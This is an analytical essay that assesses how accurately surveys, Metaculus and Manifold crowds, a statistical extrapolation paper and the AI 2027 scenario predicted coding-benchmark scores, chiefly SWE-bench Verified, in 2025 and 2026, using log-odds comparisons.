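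These two cases count against the idea that crowds always underestimate AI. But they can't be averaged with the benchmark forecasts, because when an event given an 87% chance happens, that single outcome doesn't show whether the probability was well judged or too low. Even as expectations rose, Manifold traders in August 2025 gave only a 25% chance that a model would reach a superhuman rating on Codeforces by the end of the year.

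At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it in first place. In July 2026, OpenAI entered the finals of AtCoder, a leading Japanese contest. Its models had not been good enough for the algorithm division a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). This time its system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300.

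Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that its systems couldn't have solved most of those problems six months earlier. If so, much of the improvement came after the panel's survey on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Hard problems come from similar contests, so current systems probably could beat 33% on them. However, OpenAI's AtCoder system used extra software to apply more computation during the contest, and it made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems, so a pass@1 score from the same underlying model could be much lower.

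### Questions without a usable result

CodeContests is a set of contest problems that Google DeepMind released with AlphaCode, its 2022 programming system. Manifold's question on it, *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%*, uses a more lenient measure than pass@1. Under "10@k", a model can generate any number of programs for each problem and submit up to ten of them. Filtering the programs before submission can therefore improve the score, unlike in the official APPS results for 2022 and 2023.

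In August 2025, the market's most likely year was apparently 2025, at 27%, followed by 2026 at 20% and 2024 at 19%. Neglect is a simpler explanation for the 19% on a year that had ended eight months earlier than traders suspecting that a qualifying score existed somewhere. The market had only about eight traders, and one had already commented that people had probably forgotten about it. The odds are therefore poor evidence of informed opinion, and no resolution or recent CodeContests score is readily available to compare them with.

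InterCode (Bash) tests whether a model can carry out requests by writing commands for a computer's command line. romeodean's Metaculus question on the best score before 2025 opened on 24 March 2024, and its 13 forecasters predicted 71.3%. The question resolved as Ambiguous on 1 January 2025, so the forecast was not scored.

The wording and timing of the InterCode question are unlikely to fully explain its problems. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) had almost the same wording and the same opening and closing dates. Its 25 forecasters had a median of 30.9%, and it resolved without trouble at 29.38%. Developers were competing for places on the SWE-bench leaderboard that year, while InterCode attracted much less attention.

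Cancelled questions could bias the record if they have something in common. Laboratories often stop reporting a benchmark once their models do very well on it. The missing results would then tend to be high, and forecasters would look less pessimistic than they were. InterCode may not fit this pattern, since developers can also lose interest in a benchmark long before anyone has solved it.

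## How well did forecasters predict SWE-bench Verified in 2025?

Several groups forecast the best score that would be achieved on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. The actual best score was 80.9%. The largest group, who answered a survey run by AI Digest, had a median forecast of 88%. Much smaller groups on Metaculus had medians ranging from 77% to 94%.

### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when many people were debating whether AI progress had stalled. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional, and 378 people answered the one on SWE-bench Verified.

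The respondents were not a representative sample of AI researchers. AI Digest promoted the survey on Twitter, through its mailing list and through personal networks. Some well-known forecasters and researchers also shared their own answers, which may have brought in their followers. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers and reports that 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of them with five years or less.

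Respondents also expected AI to advance quickly. Half expected machines able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people to arrive by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Any bias in such a group would probably be towards forecasting too much progress.

Forecasters in the survey predicted "the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025". A Manifold market with the same title as the survey question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, used the survey's detailed rules. Systems could use any scaffold, but they could not submit several answers and keep whichever passed the hidden tests. Their computing power also could not cost more than a human's wages for the same work. AI Digest could adjust or reject a score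 if there was evidence that contamination had raised it substantially.

The survey's forecast is the median of the respondents' own medians. Respondents had to predict more than eleven months ahead, and they answered similar questions about four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Result minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
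| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning tasks) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so scores above 1 are possible.

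SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks for which the median forecast was too high. The same respondents underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. General overconfidence about AI therefore doesn't explain the 88% forecast very well.

The other four results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI suspects that stronger, untested models would have scored higher. Respondents were told that the best Cybench score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

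The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was 40%. The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified also combines answers from before and after the announcement, which changed the starting point for that forecast too.

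The 80.9% also depends on the scaffold. It matches the score that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Simon Willison found the same model in first place with 76.8% in the SWE-bench team's listing for its minimal set-up. AI Digest's question allowed better scaffolds, so 80.9% is the right score for judging this forecast. But the same forecast for the minimal set-up would have missed by 11 points instead of 7.

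### Which score did the forecasters start from?

When the survey opened, the best score was 55%, from Amazon's Q Developer Agent. The best score rose to about 62% during December. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* reported its score as 71.7%, 22.8 points higher than o1's.

Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's announced score. In their May 2025 update, they described it as "PASS@5 (best of 5 attempts)", which the survey's rules didn't allow. By their account, the record had risen from 62% in December to 70% by early May, slightly below o3's score. Epoch AI's review, however, lists 71.7% as the score after o3. The two accounts, both involving the survey's organisers, therefore differ on how much progress was left to predict.

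OpenAI describes how it ran the test in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It gave every model "5 tries to generate a candidate patch" (a proposed edit to the code), counted the task as unsolved if the model failed after five tries, and averaged the results over three trials.

This wording could mean that OpenAI ran the hidden tests on each of up to five patches and counted the task as solved if any of them passed, which would be pass@5, as AI Digest thought. It could also mean that a model had five chances to produce a usable patch, and that OpenAI graded only one. A model that was poor at formatting edits might need the extra tries to get one, but they would give it no information about the hidden tests.

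The other scores in the same comparison support the second interpretation. OpenAI applied the five-try rule to all its models and says that o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points, o1 beat o1-preview by 8.6, and o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1. Subtracting these margins from o3's 71.7% leaves about 32% for GPT-4o, almost the same as the 33.2% that OpenAI reported when it released the benchmark. If the five tries had been graded attempts, GPT-4o should have scored much higher. On SWE-rebench V2's Go tasks, for example, two extra attempts raised Opus-4.5's score by 10 points.

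This comparison is inconclusive because it assumes the 33.2% was an ordinary single-answer score. OpenAI also says it applied no special strategies for using extra computation on SWE-bench Verified, which is hard to reconcile with a best-of-five score but doesn't quite rule one out. The 71.7% was probably closer to pass@1 than to pass@5, and AI Digest's stated reason for excluding it looks weak.

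The survey's cost limit might have given AI Digest a better reason. OpenAI had not released o3, and outsiders could only guess what it cost to run. AI Digest marked o3's FrontierMath score as unconfirmed because of this uncertainty, and could have done the same for its SWE-bench Verified score.

OpenAI reported the number of attempts more clearly for its later scores, but it left out some of the tasks. For the released version of o3, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a new scaffold and a pass@1 score averaged over four tries at each task. OpenAI ran these tests on a fixed set of 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own systems, and its release page for o3 says the same. A score of 70% on those 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23.

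Whether respondents had the 71.7% in mind also matters more than whether it was officially acceptable. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it, so about two-thirds could have known about the higher score. But AI Digest took several weeks to update the reference scores in the survey, and Epoch AI found that some people who predicted slower progress were starting from 55%. Since no single starting point is right for everyone, it makes sense to measure the forecast error from both 55% and 71.7%.

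### How large was the miss?

The median respondent expected a gain of 33 points from a baseline of 55%, and the actual gain was 25.9 points, or 78% of the forecast gain. Measured from a baseline of 71.7%, the expected gain was 16.3 points and the actual gain was 9.2 points, or 56% of the forecast gain.

Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison because they get harder to gain near 100%. A system must eliminate a tenth of its failures to go from 50% to 55%, but half of them to go from 90% to 95%.

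Log-odds take this into account. For a score s, written as a fraction, they are

L(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

where s / (1 − s) is the number of solved tasks for each unsolved one. The log-odds are 0 at a score of 50% and grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. If scores follow a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve with a ceiling at 100%, then the log-odds rise in a straight line. Equal gains in log-odds are then equal amounts of progress, whether the score is 50% or 90%.

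The forecast of 88% has log-odds of 1.99, and the result of 80.9% has log-odds of 1.44. Subtracting the log-odds of each starting score gives the gains. The middle row uses 62.2%, the best score on the public leaderboard at the end of December 2024:

| Starting score | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds | Actual gain as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.0% | 1.79 | 1.24 | 69% |
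| 62.2% | 1.49 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 71.7% | 1.06 | 0.51 | 48% |

Measured in log-odds, forecasters who started from 55% saw about two-thirds of the progress they expected, and those who started from o3's score saw about half. The miss looks worse in log-odds than in percentage points because the missing points were the hardest to gain. The best system would have failed 60 of the 500 tasks at 88%, but it scored 80.9% and failed about 95.

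The calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible. If faults in the benchmark limited scores to 95%, the shares would be 65% from the lowest starting point and 44% from the highest, so the assumption doesn't make much difference.

In log-odds, the SWE-bench Verified forecast missed by about as much as the OSWorld forecast (0.55 and 0.57), although the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7.1 points too high and the OSWorld forecast was 12.6 points too low. The Cybench forecast missed by nearly twice as much, at 1.03. The survey's good reputation on benchmarks therefore comes mostly from RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and the FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck.

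### Why did respondents expect a higher score?

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI summarises three arguments for a high score on SWE-bench Verified. One was that the benchmark's tasks suit reasoning models, because programs can be run and checked, which makes it fairly easy to train a model on such tasks. The large lead of o3 over o1 seemed to support this.

Another was that laboratories were trying hard to do well on this benchmark. Anthropic often put it first in its announcements of new models, and some people's job was to raise the score. This is a good reason to expect faster progress than on a benchmark that laboratories ignore, but it doesn't help much in predicting where the score will end up. Laboratories had also already been working on SWE-bench Verified in 2024, so they had presumably made some of the easy gains by then.

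The last argument was that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, but a score of 72% was a reason to expect progress in percentage points to slow down over the year. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, its slope at score s is proportional to s(1 − s), so the slope is about four-fifths of the maximum at 72% and about two-fifths at 88%. Respondents who began from 72% expected the score to approach a ceiling of around 90%, and a lower ceiling makes the slowdown start even earlier.

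Epoch AI accepts all three arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%. It doubts that faulty tasks kept scores down to 80%, citing estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors. In its own runs of many models, 87% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. It suggests that models may have failed some tasks that were possible, or that the outcome was partly chance, and concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much.

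The 87% is a bigger problem for the forecast than Epoch AI suggests, because a single system would have had to solve more tasks than all of those models had solved between them to score 88%. A better scaffold or a new model could have done this, since the 87% only covers what models had solved so far. But 88% was still a demanding prediction, even if the tests were nearly perfect.

Luck within a single run can't explain much of the gap either. If a model had an independent 81% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its score would be only 1.8 points, about a quarter of the 7-point miss. Real scores vary even less, because models solve many tasks almost every time. Luck in the timing of releases is more plausible, because delaying a strong model from December 2025 to January 2026 would have lowered the 2025 record.

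The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* draws a stronger conclusion, calling progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow". It compares the survey's miss with that of the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, whose forecast was also too high. The similarity is only modest extra evidence, because the group helped run the survey and both forecasts were for the same benchmark in the same year.

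Epoch AI's advice seems about right for forecasts of AI progress in general. One overestimate among five benchmarks doesn't show a general tendency to overestimate, especially when most of the 80% credible intervals respondents gave contained the result. The case for updating is stronger for benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified. When a score is already above 70%, forecasters should expect it to rise more slowly, even if the models are improving as fast as before.

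### Did beliefs about the future of AI make a difference?

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to make higher forecasts on the benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that these views don't have to go together, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that they mean much for real work. One might still expect the survey's results to show which group understood AI progress better.

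People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did not predict benchmark results better than people who expected it later. Their mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the other group, where higher is better. Individual scores on the survey's leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2, so this difference is tiny. Epoch AI's test gave p = 0.39, meaning that if the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time.

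The groups may have scored alike because high forecasts helped on some questions and hurt on others. For example, Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th out of 413. He and two of his colleagues did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. Relative to other respondents, he did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected too much progress.

The AI Futures Project also notes that its respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030. It says that, naively, this would indicate that the world is roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030. But people who gave later dates were just as accurate, so the benchmark results give little reason to prefer 2030 or a later date.

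### Did other forecasts do better?

Metaculus hosted the survey's question too, and forecasters there could change their answers during the year. Manifold had two markets on it. For the matching Manifold market, which offered ranges of scores instead of a single number, the medians below assume that traders spread their probability evenly within each range:

| Forecast | Date | Participants | Central forecast | Result minus forecast |
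|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | 30 Nov 2024 – 20 Jan 2025 | 378 | 88% | −7.1 |
| Metaculus, survey question | 21 Dec 2024 | 5 | 79.8% | +1.1 |
| Manifold, prize version | 12 Feb 2025 | 15 | about 86% | about −5 |
| Metaculus, Harvard student group | 17 Feb 2025 | 10 | 94.2% | −13.3 |
| Metaculus, survey question | 22 Feb 2025 | 4 | 77.3% | +3.6 |
| Manifold, separate market | probably mid-2025 | 17 | 85.4% | −4.5 |
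| Manifold, matching market | late Oct 2025 | 51 | about 83% | about −2 |
| Metaculus, survey question | last displayed, undated | not shown | 81.8% | −0.9 |

The best early forecast came from five people on Metaculus. The day after OpenAI announced o3, their median forecast for *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* was 79.8%, with quartiles of 74.5% and 85.4%. One forecast from five people doesn't establish that Metaculus forecasters are more careful than survey respondents.

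The forecasts on the other benchmarks suggest otherwise. In February 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* listed medians for all five benchmarks, each based on three to five people. The medians were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench, 52.3% for OSWorld, 14% for FrontierMath and 1.01 for RE-Bench. All five were below the eventual results, and the FrontierMath median was too low by nearly 27 points. These few forecasters expected less progress than the survey's respondents on almost every benchmark, which happened to make their forecast more accurate only on SWE-bench Verified.

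The SWE-bench Verified median had also moved by 12 points in the week before it reached 77.3%. Its last displayed value, 81.8%, was very close to the result, but a forecast from December would deserve little credit because the record was probably already 80.9% by the end of November.

A second Metaculus crowd was much further off. Between 9 and 17 February 2025, Metaculus (2025) put the same question to a community run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Its ten forecasters had a median of 94.2%, with an interquartile range of 90.5% to 96.9%. That median was 17 points above the other Metaculus crowd's in the same month, although both groups had access to the same news. The forecasts of small crowds like these depend mostly on who takes part.

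Manifold's traders moved towards the right answer, a score between 75% and 85%, during 2025. When the prize version of the market closed on 12 February, traders gave that range a 24% chance and any higher score a 58% chance. By late October, traders in the matching play-money market gave the range a 59% chance, but they still gave any higher score a 36% chance.

Some of the traders' comments explain the move. One trader noted that the leaderboard's top score had risen from 54.2% to 62.2% in December 2024, then by only a couple of points in early January, and then not at all for more than 30 days. Another thought that a few months of engineering work could raise the score to 75%, even without new models, and that the outcome depended mainly on how many tasks were faulty. A third complained that OpenAI was reporting scores on only 477 tasks.

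The separate market, Manifold Markets' *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025*, had an expected score of 85.4% when it had 17 traders, probably around the middle of the year. That might have seemed sensible given the recent trend. Binksmith and colleagues put the record at 62% in December and 70% on 8 May, and a straight line through those two scores reaches about 85% at the end of the year. Extending the line in log-odds instead gives about 82%, which is much closer to the result. Two data points are very weak evidence for any curve, but the two methods differ by about as much as the market's remaining error.

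Two older Metaculus questions asked when SWE-bench Verified scores would pass a fixed threshold. On *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), the median date from 11 forecasters was 2 August 2025. The question resolved as 12 June, seven weeks earlier, so progress up to 75% was slightly faster than they expected. This resolution conflicts with the AI Futures Project's record of 2025 scores, in which the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Metaculus presumably accepted a score that the AI Futures Project left out, perhaps from one of the more elaborate systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard.

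Metaculus forecasters were too optimistic about when a model would reach 90%. In February 2025, the 13 forecasters on *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had a median date of 21 September 2025, with quartiles of March 2025 and July 2026. The best score at the end of December was 80.9%, so the true date must be more than three months after the median.

Together, the two medians implied that the best score would rise from 75% to 90% in about seven weeks. The crowds were small and their medians may date from different times, so probably nobody held exactly that view. Going from 75% to 90% is a gain of 1.10 in log-odds, more than the 0.90 gain from 55% to 75%. Forecasters who thought of 90% as another 15 points would have underestimated how far away it was.

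## Did trend extrapolations and written scenarios predict better?

The most detailed statistical forecast of SWE-bench Verified scores came out in February 2025, a few weeks after the AI 2025 survey closed. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that the best systems would score 87% in January 2026, which was one point below the survey's median and about 6 points too high. They also predicted that models with a plain scaffold would score 54%, which was about 20 points too low. In April 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, which was more than 10 points too high.

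### How the extrapolation works

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict benchmark scores from facts that are public for nearly every new model. Their simplest method was to fit an S-curve directly to scores and release dates. They also tried first predicting a model's general ability, then predicting its benchmark score from that.

For their final forecasts, they measured general ability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. As in chess, a model's rating depends on which opponents it beats. The method has three steps:

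1. Find the frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on Elo rating.
2. Fit a straight line to the frontier models, z = cx + d, where x is the release date and z is the Elo rating.
3. Fit an S-curve to all the models that have a benchmark score, y = σ(ez + f), where y is the score as a fraction and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

To forecast a score, one puts a future date into the line to get an Elo rating, then puts that rating into the S-curve. Combining the two formulas gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f). Since σ is the inverse of the log-odds function L, this is the same as

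L(y) = ec·x + (ed + f)

The forecast is a straight line in log-odds, with a slope of ec. Fitting an S-curve directly to release dates also gives a straight line in log-odds, so the Elo step only changes how the slope is estimated. It allows the estimate to use more data, because weaker models help to fit the S-curve and models without a benchmark score help to fit the line of Elo against release date.

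### How well did the method do on past data?

Pimpale and colleagues tested six versions of the method on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, then fitted each version to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight. An error of 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

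| Step in between | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

PC-1, the first principal component, is a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in models' scores across a set of benchmarks. Predicting PC-1 from release date, and then benchmark score from PC-1, had the lowest error, 0.082. Pimpale and colleagues instead chose the version that used Elo ratings, which had an error of 0.095, because many frontier models lacked the full set of benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1, while nearly all the publicly available ones had an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. Pimpale and colleagues also ruled out starting from training computation, because companies had mostly stopped disclosing it.

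This was a sensible choice, but the test only weakly supports an eleven-month forecast of a coding benchmark. None of the six benchmarks involved an AI agent working in a code base. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and with so few frontier models, a difference of 0.013 between two methods could easily be due to chance.

### What did it predict for January 2026?

Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold of their own. The scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python session and a file editor, and limited each task to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with this scaffold, while the best system on the public leaderboard known to use the same model had solved 62.2%.

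The paper therefore makes two forecasts. The "low-elicitation" forecast extends the trend in the paper's own results, and the "high-elicitation" forecast also includes public leaderboard scores. For January 2026, the forecasts were 54% and 87%. The introduction gives slightly different figures, 55% and 85%, without explaining the difference.

The 87% forecast was 6.1 points above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. In log-odds, it was 0.46 too high, or 0.29 using the introduction's 85%. The forecast was based on data from the public leaderboard. Counting only systems listed there would make the miss 7.8 points, because *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists a system from Sonar, also built on Claude Opus 4.5, at 79.2% on 5 December 2025.

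The 54% forecast is best compared with the SWE-bench team's "bash-only" results, for which every model uses the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists these results as they stood in or after mid-December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 74.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.2% and GPT-5.2 with 71.8%. The forecast was about 20 points too low. In log-odds, the error was 0.91, twice that of the 87% forecast. Scores had already passed 54% by July 2025, when the SWE-bench team announced a score of 65% with mini-SWE-agent.

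The two plain scaffolds differ. Mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools, but the 50-message limit in Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold could have cut off some long attempts. Such details can affect scores. Epoch AI reports on its SWE-bench page that scores improved significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its own simple scaffold, environments and token limits. Still, a message limit seems unlikely to account for most of a 20-point gap.

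A better defence of the 54% is that it was a forecast for models that don't use much extra computation while answering. The trend was based almost entirely on such models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models such as o1 could make progress faster than their forecasts. By the end of 2025, the leading models all reasoned at length, so even runs with a plain scaffold used a lot of extra computation. This defence is only partly convincing, because GPT-5.2 scored 69.0% without the high-reasoning setting, only 2.8 points less than with it. Even if the defence holds, it means the forecast had little to do with the models people would be using.

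### Did the gap between plain and elaborate scaffolds close?

The two forecasts together imply that good elicitation would still add 33 points in January 2026. It actually added about 6:

| | Plain scaffold | Best elicitation | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, early 2025 | 33% | 62.2% | 29.2 | 1.21 |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 33 | 1.74 |
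| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 74.4% | 80.9% | 6.5 | 0.38 |

The gap shrank by more than two-thirds in log-odds, although the forecast was that it would grow. The remaining gap may be smaller than 6.5 points, because the 74.4% came from a run at medium reasoning effort. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports 76.8% for the same model at high effort, in a newer version of the plain scaffold.

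One likely reason for the error is that leaderboard scores rose in 2024 both because models improved and because developers learned to get more out of the models they had. For example, *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* lists three scores for an agent from the company EPAM, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet each time and solved 39.6% of the tasks in October 2024, 55.4% in December and 62.8% in February 2025. (Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so the first score may come from an older version.) Extending a trend that includes gains like these assumes that developers will keep finding them.

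Models seem to have learned to do much of what the scaffolds had done for them, such as locating the bug, writing a test and retrying after a failure. This would explain why the plain-scaffold forecast was too low and the other forecast was too high.

By 2026, an elaborate scaffold no longer guaranteed a higher score. On Vals AI's SWE-bench page, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% with the simpler mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, though. The Claude Code runs took about a quarter as long per task and cost about a third as much, so the model probably did less work in them.

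### When did a model first pass 90%?

The record barely moved in the first three months of 2026. The SWE-bench page on the website There's An AI For That, which collects scores that companies report for their own models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on 5 February and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% on 19 February, both slightly below the 80.9% from November.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which seems to be the first score above 90%. According to hugobowne's SWE-bench notes, this was an average over five trials on the 500 tasks, with the model at maximum reasoning effort. Outsiders could not easily check the result because Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, a restriction that its *System Card* (2026) attributes to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that nobody had independently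 verified the scores.

The first independent result above 90% was probably Claude Fable 5's 95.0%, which Vals AI measured with mini-SWE-agent. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as an update of Mythos Preview for general use. Fable 5 was released by 1 July, based on *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026). By 1 September, Vals AI had measured ten models above 90%, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%.

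A strong score for its successor makes the 93.9% for Mythos Preview easier to believe, but an independent test in April might still have given it a score below 90%. Vals AI often measures lower scores than the companies report. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported 87.6% and Vals AI measured 82.0%. Contamination is another reason to doubt any score this high, whoever measured it.

Pimpale and colleagues expected the best systems to reach 90% around March 2026. They estimated their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to random resamples of the data (here 10,000) to see how much the answer varies. This gave a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The forecast was about a month early by Anthropic's measurement and three or four months early by Vals AI's, and both dates are well inside the interval.

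This was much more accurate than the Metaculus crowd's median forecast, also from February 2025, which put the same threshold more than six months before Anthropic's announcement.

The low-elicitation forecast did badly here too. It predicted a score of 90% in January 2028, but Fable 5 passed 90% with a plain scaffold about a year and a half earlier.

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high for January but only a month off on the date for 90%, partly because 6 points represented little time on a curve this steep. The forecast rises from 87% in January to 90% around March, a gain of about 0.3 in log-odds over two months. At that rate, it would have passed 80.9% around the start of October 2025. Anthropic reported that score for Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so the best systems were about two months behind the forecast at that point. This calculation is rough because the two forecast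 dates come from slightly different procedures and the paper rounds both.

The other part is luck. The record stayed near 81% until early April, when the forecast was already above 90%. If Anthropic had kept the Mythos Preview results private, the next big score would have been 87.6% for Opus 4.7, and the forecast for 90% would have been at least three months early.

### Was 85% a good probability for passing 90%?

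Ren and Khoja's *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, dated 30 December 2025, gave an 85% probability that a frontier system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. This was one of several predictions under the heading of continued rapid progress with no "wall".

This happened almost five months before the deadline. Their wording doesn't specify who must measure the score or whether the model must be publicly available, but neither point changes the answer, because Kaliaperumal's paper, dated August 2026, already cites Vals AI's scores above 90% for several generally available models.

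The forecast was riskier than its outcome suggests. The best system was failing about 95 of the 500 tasks, and it would have to fail fewer than 50. The record had risen from 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to 80.9% in November 2025, a gain of 1.48 in log-odds over thirteen months. At that rate, it would pass 90% in mid-June 2026, only eleven weeks before the deadline. A delay to one major release could have made the forecast fail, so the trend alone did not justify 85% confidence.

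On Metaculus's baseline scale, a constant 85% scores about 77 out of 100, though a single outcome can't show whether 85% was well calibrated.

### How did *AI 2027* do?

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later reported that the actual best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1.

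The forecast was 10.5 points too high after only a few months. The predicted gain was 13 points and the actual gain was 2.5, which is 19% of the predicted gain, or 16% when both are measured in log-odds. The first reported score above 85% was Mythos Preview's in April 2026, about nine months late.

The AI Futures Project was already generous in counting Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August, as "mid-2025", but it also overlooked some higher scores. Yu and colleagues' copy of the public leaderboard lists a system called TRAE at 75.2% on 12 June 2025. Metaculus's question about reaching 75% resolved that same day, so this is probably the score Metaculus accepted. The leaderboard also lists EPAM's agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, at 76.8% on 4 August. Using that score would raise the actual gain to 4.8 points, still well under half of what the scenario predicted.

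The scenario's starting point of 72% was also debatable. It matches o3's announced score, which AI Digest did not accept. By AI Digest's count, the record was still only 70% in May 2025, a month after the scenario was published, so the starting point was about 2 points too high.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario by calculating a "pace of progress" for each prediction, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Its preferred estimate across all the quantitative predictions was about 0.65. The project averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84.

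SWE-bench Verified was one of the scenario's worst predictions, and other measures of AI progress did not show the same slowdown. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons, the length of coding task that a model can complete at a given success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the project's forecasting model. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the project originally published, but that graph contained an error. The SWE-bench Verified forecast probably failed mainly for reasons specific to the benchmark, or because a few months is too short for a smooth trend to be useful.

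### An extrapolation from 2024

People were extrapolating SWE-bench scores well before the Verified subset had a long record. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it presented as an AI software engineer, and researchers released the open scaffold SWE-agent, which solved 12.47% of the original benchmark. In an online discussion in the following months, one commenter fitted a polynomial to SWE-bench scores by model release date, a method the commenter called "very naive", and projected a score of at least 80% by November 2025.

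Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified on 24 November 2025, so the forecast was right to the month if that version of the benchmark counts. The commenter wrote only "SWE-Bench", however, and most of the data at the time would have come from the original 2,294 tasks. Those tasks are harder, and developers had largely stopped using them by late 2025. There is no comparable score on them to check the forecast against.

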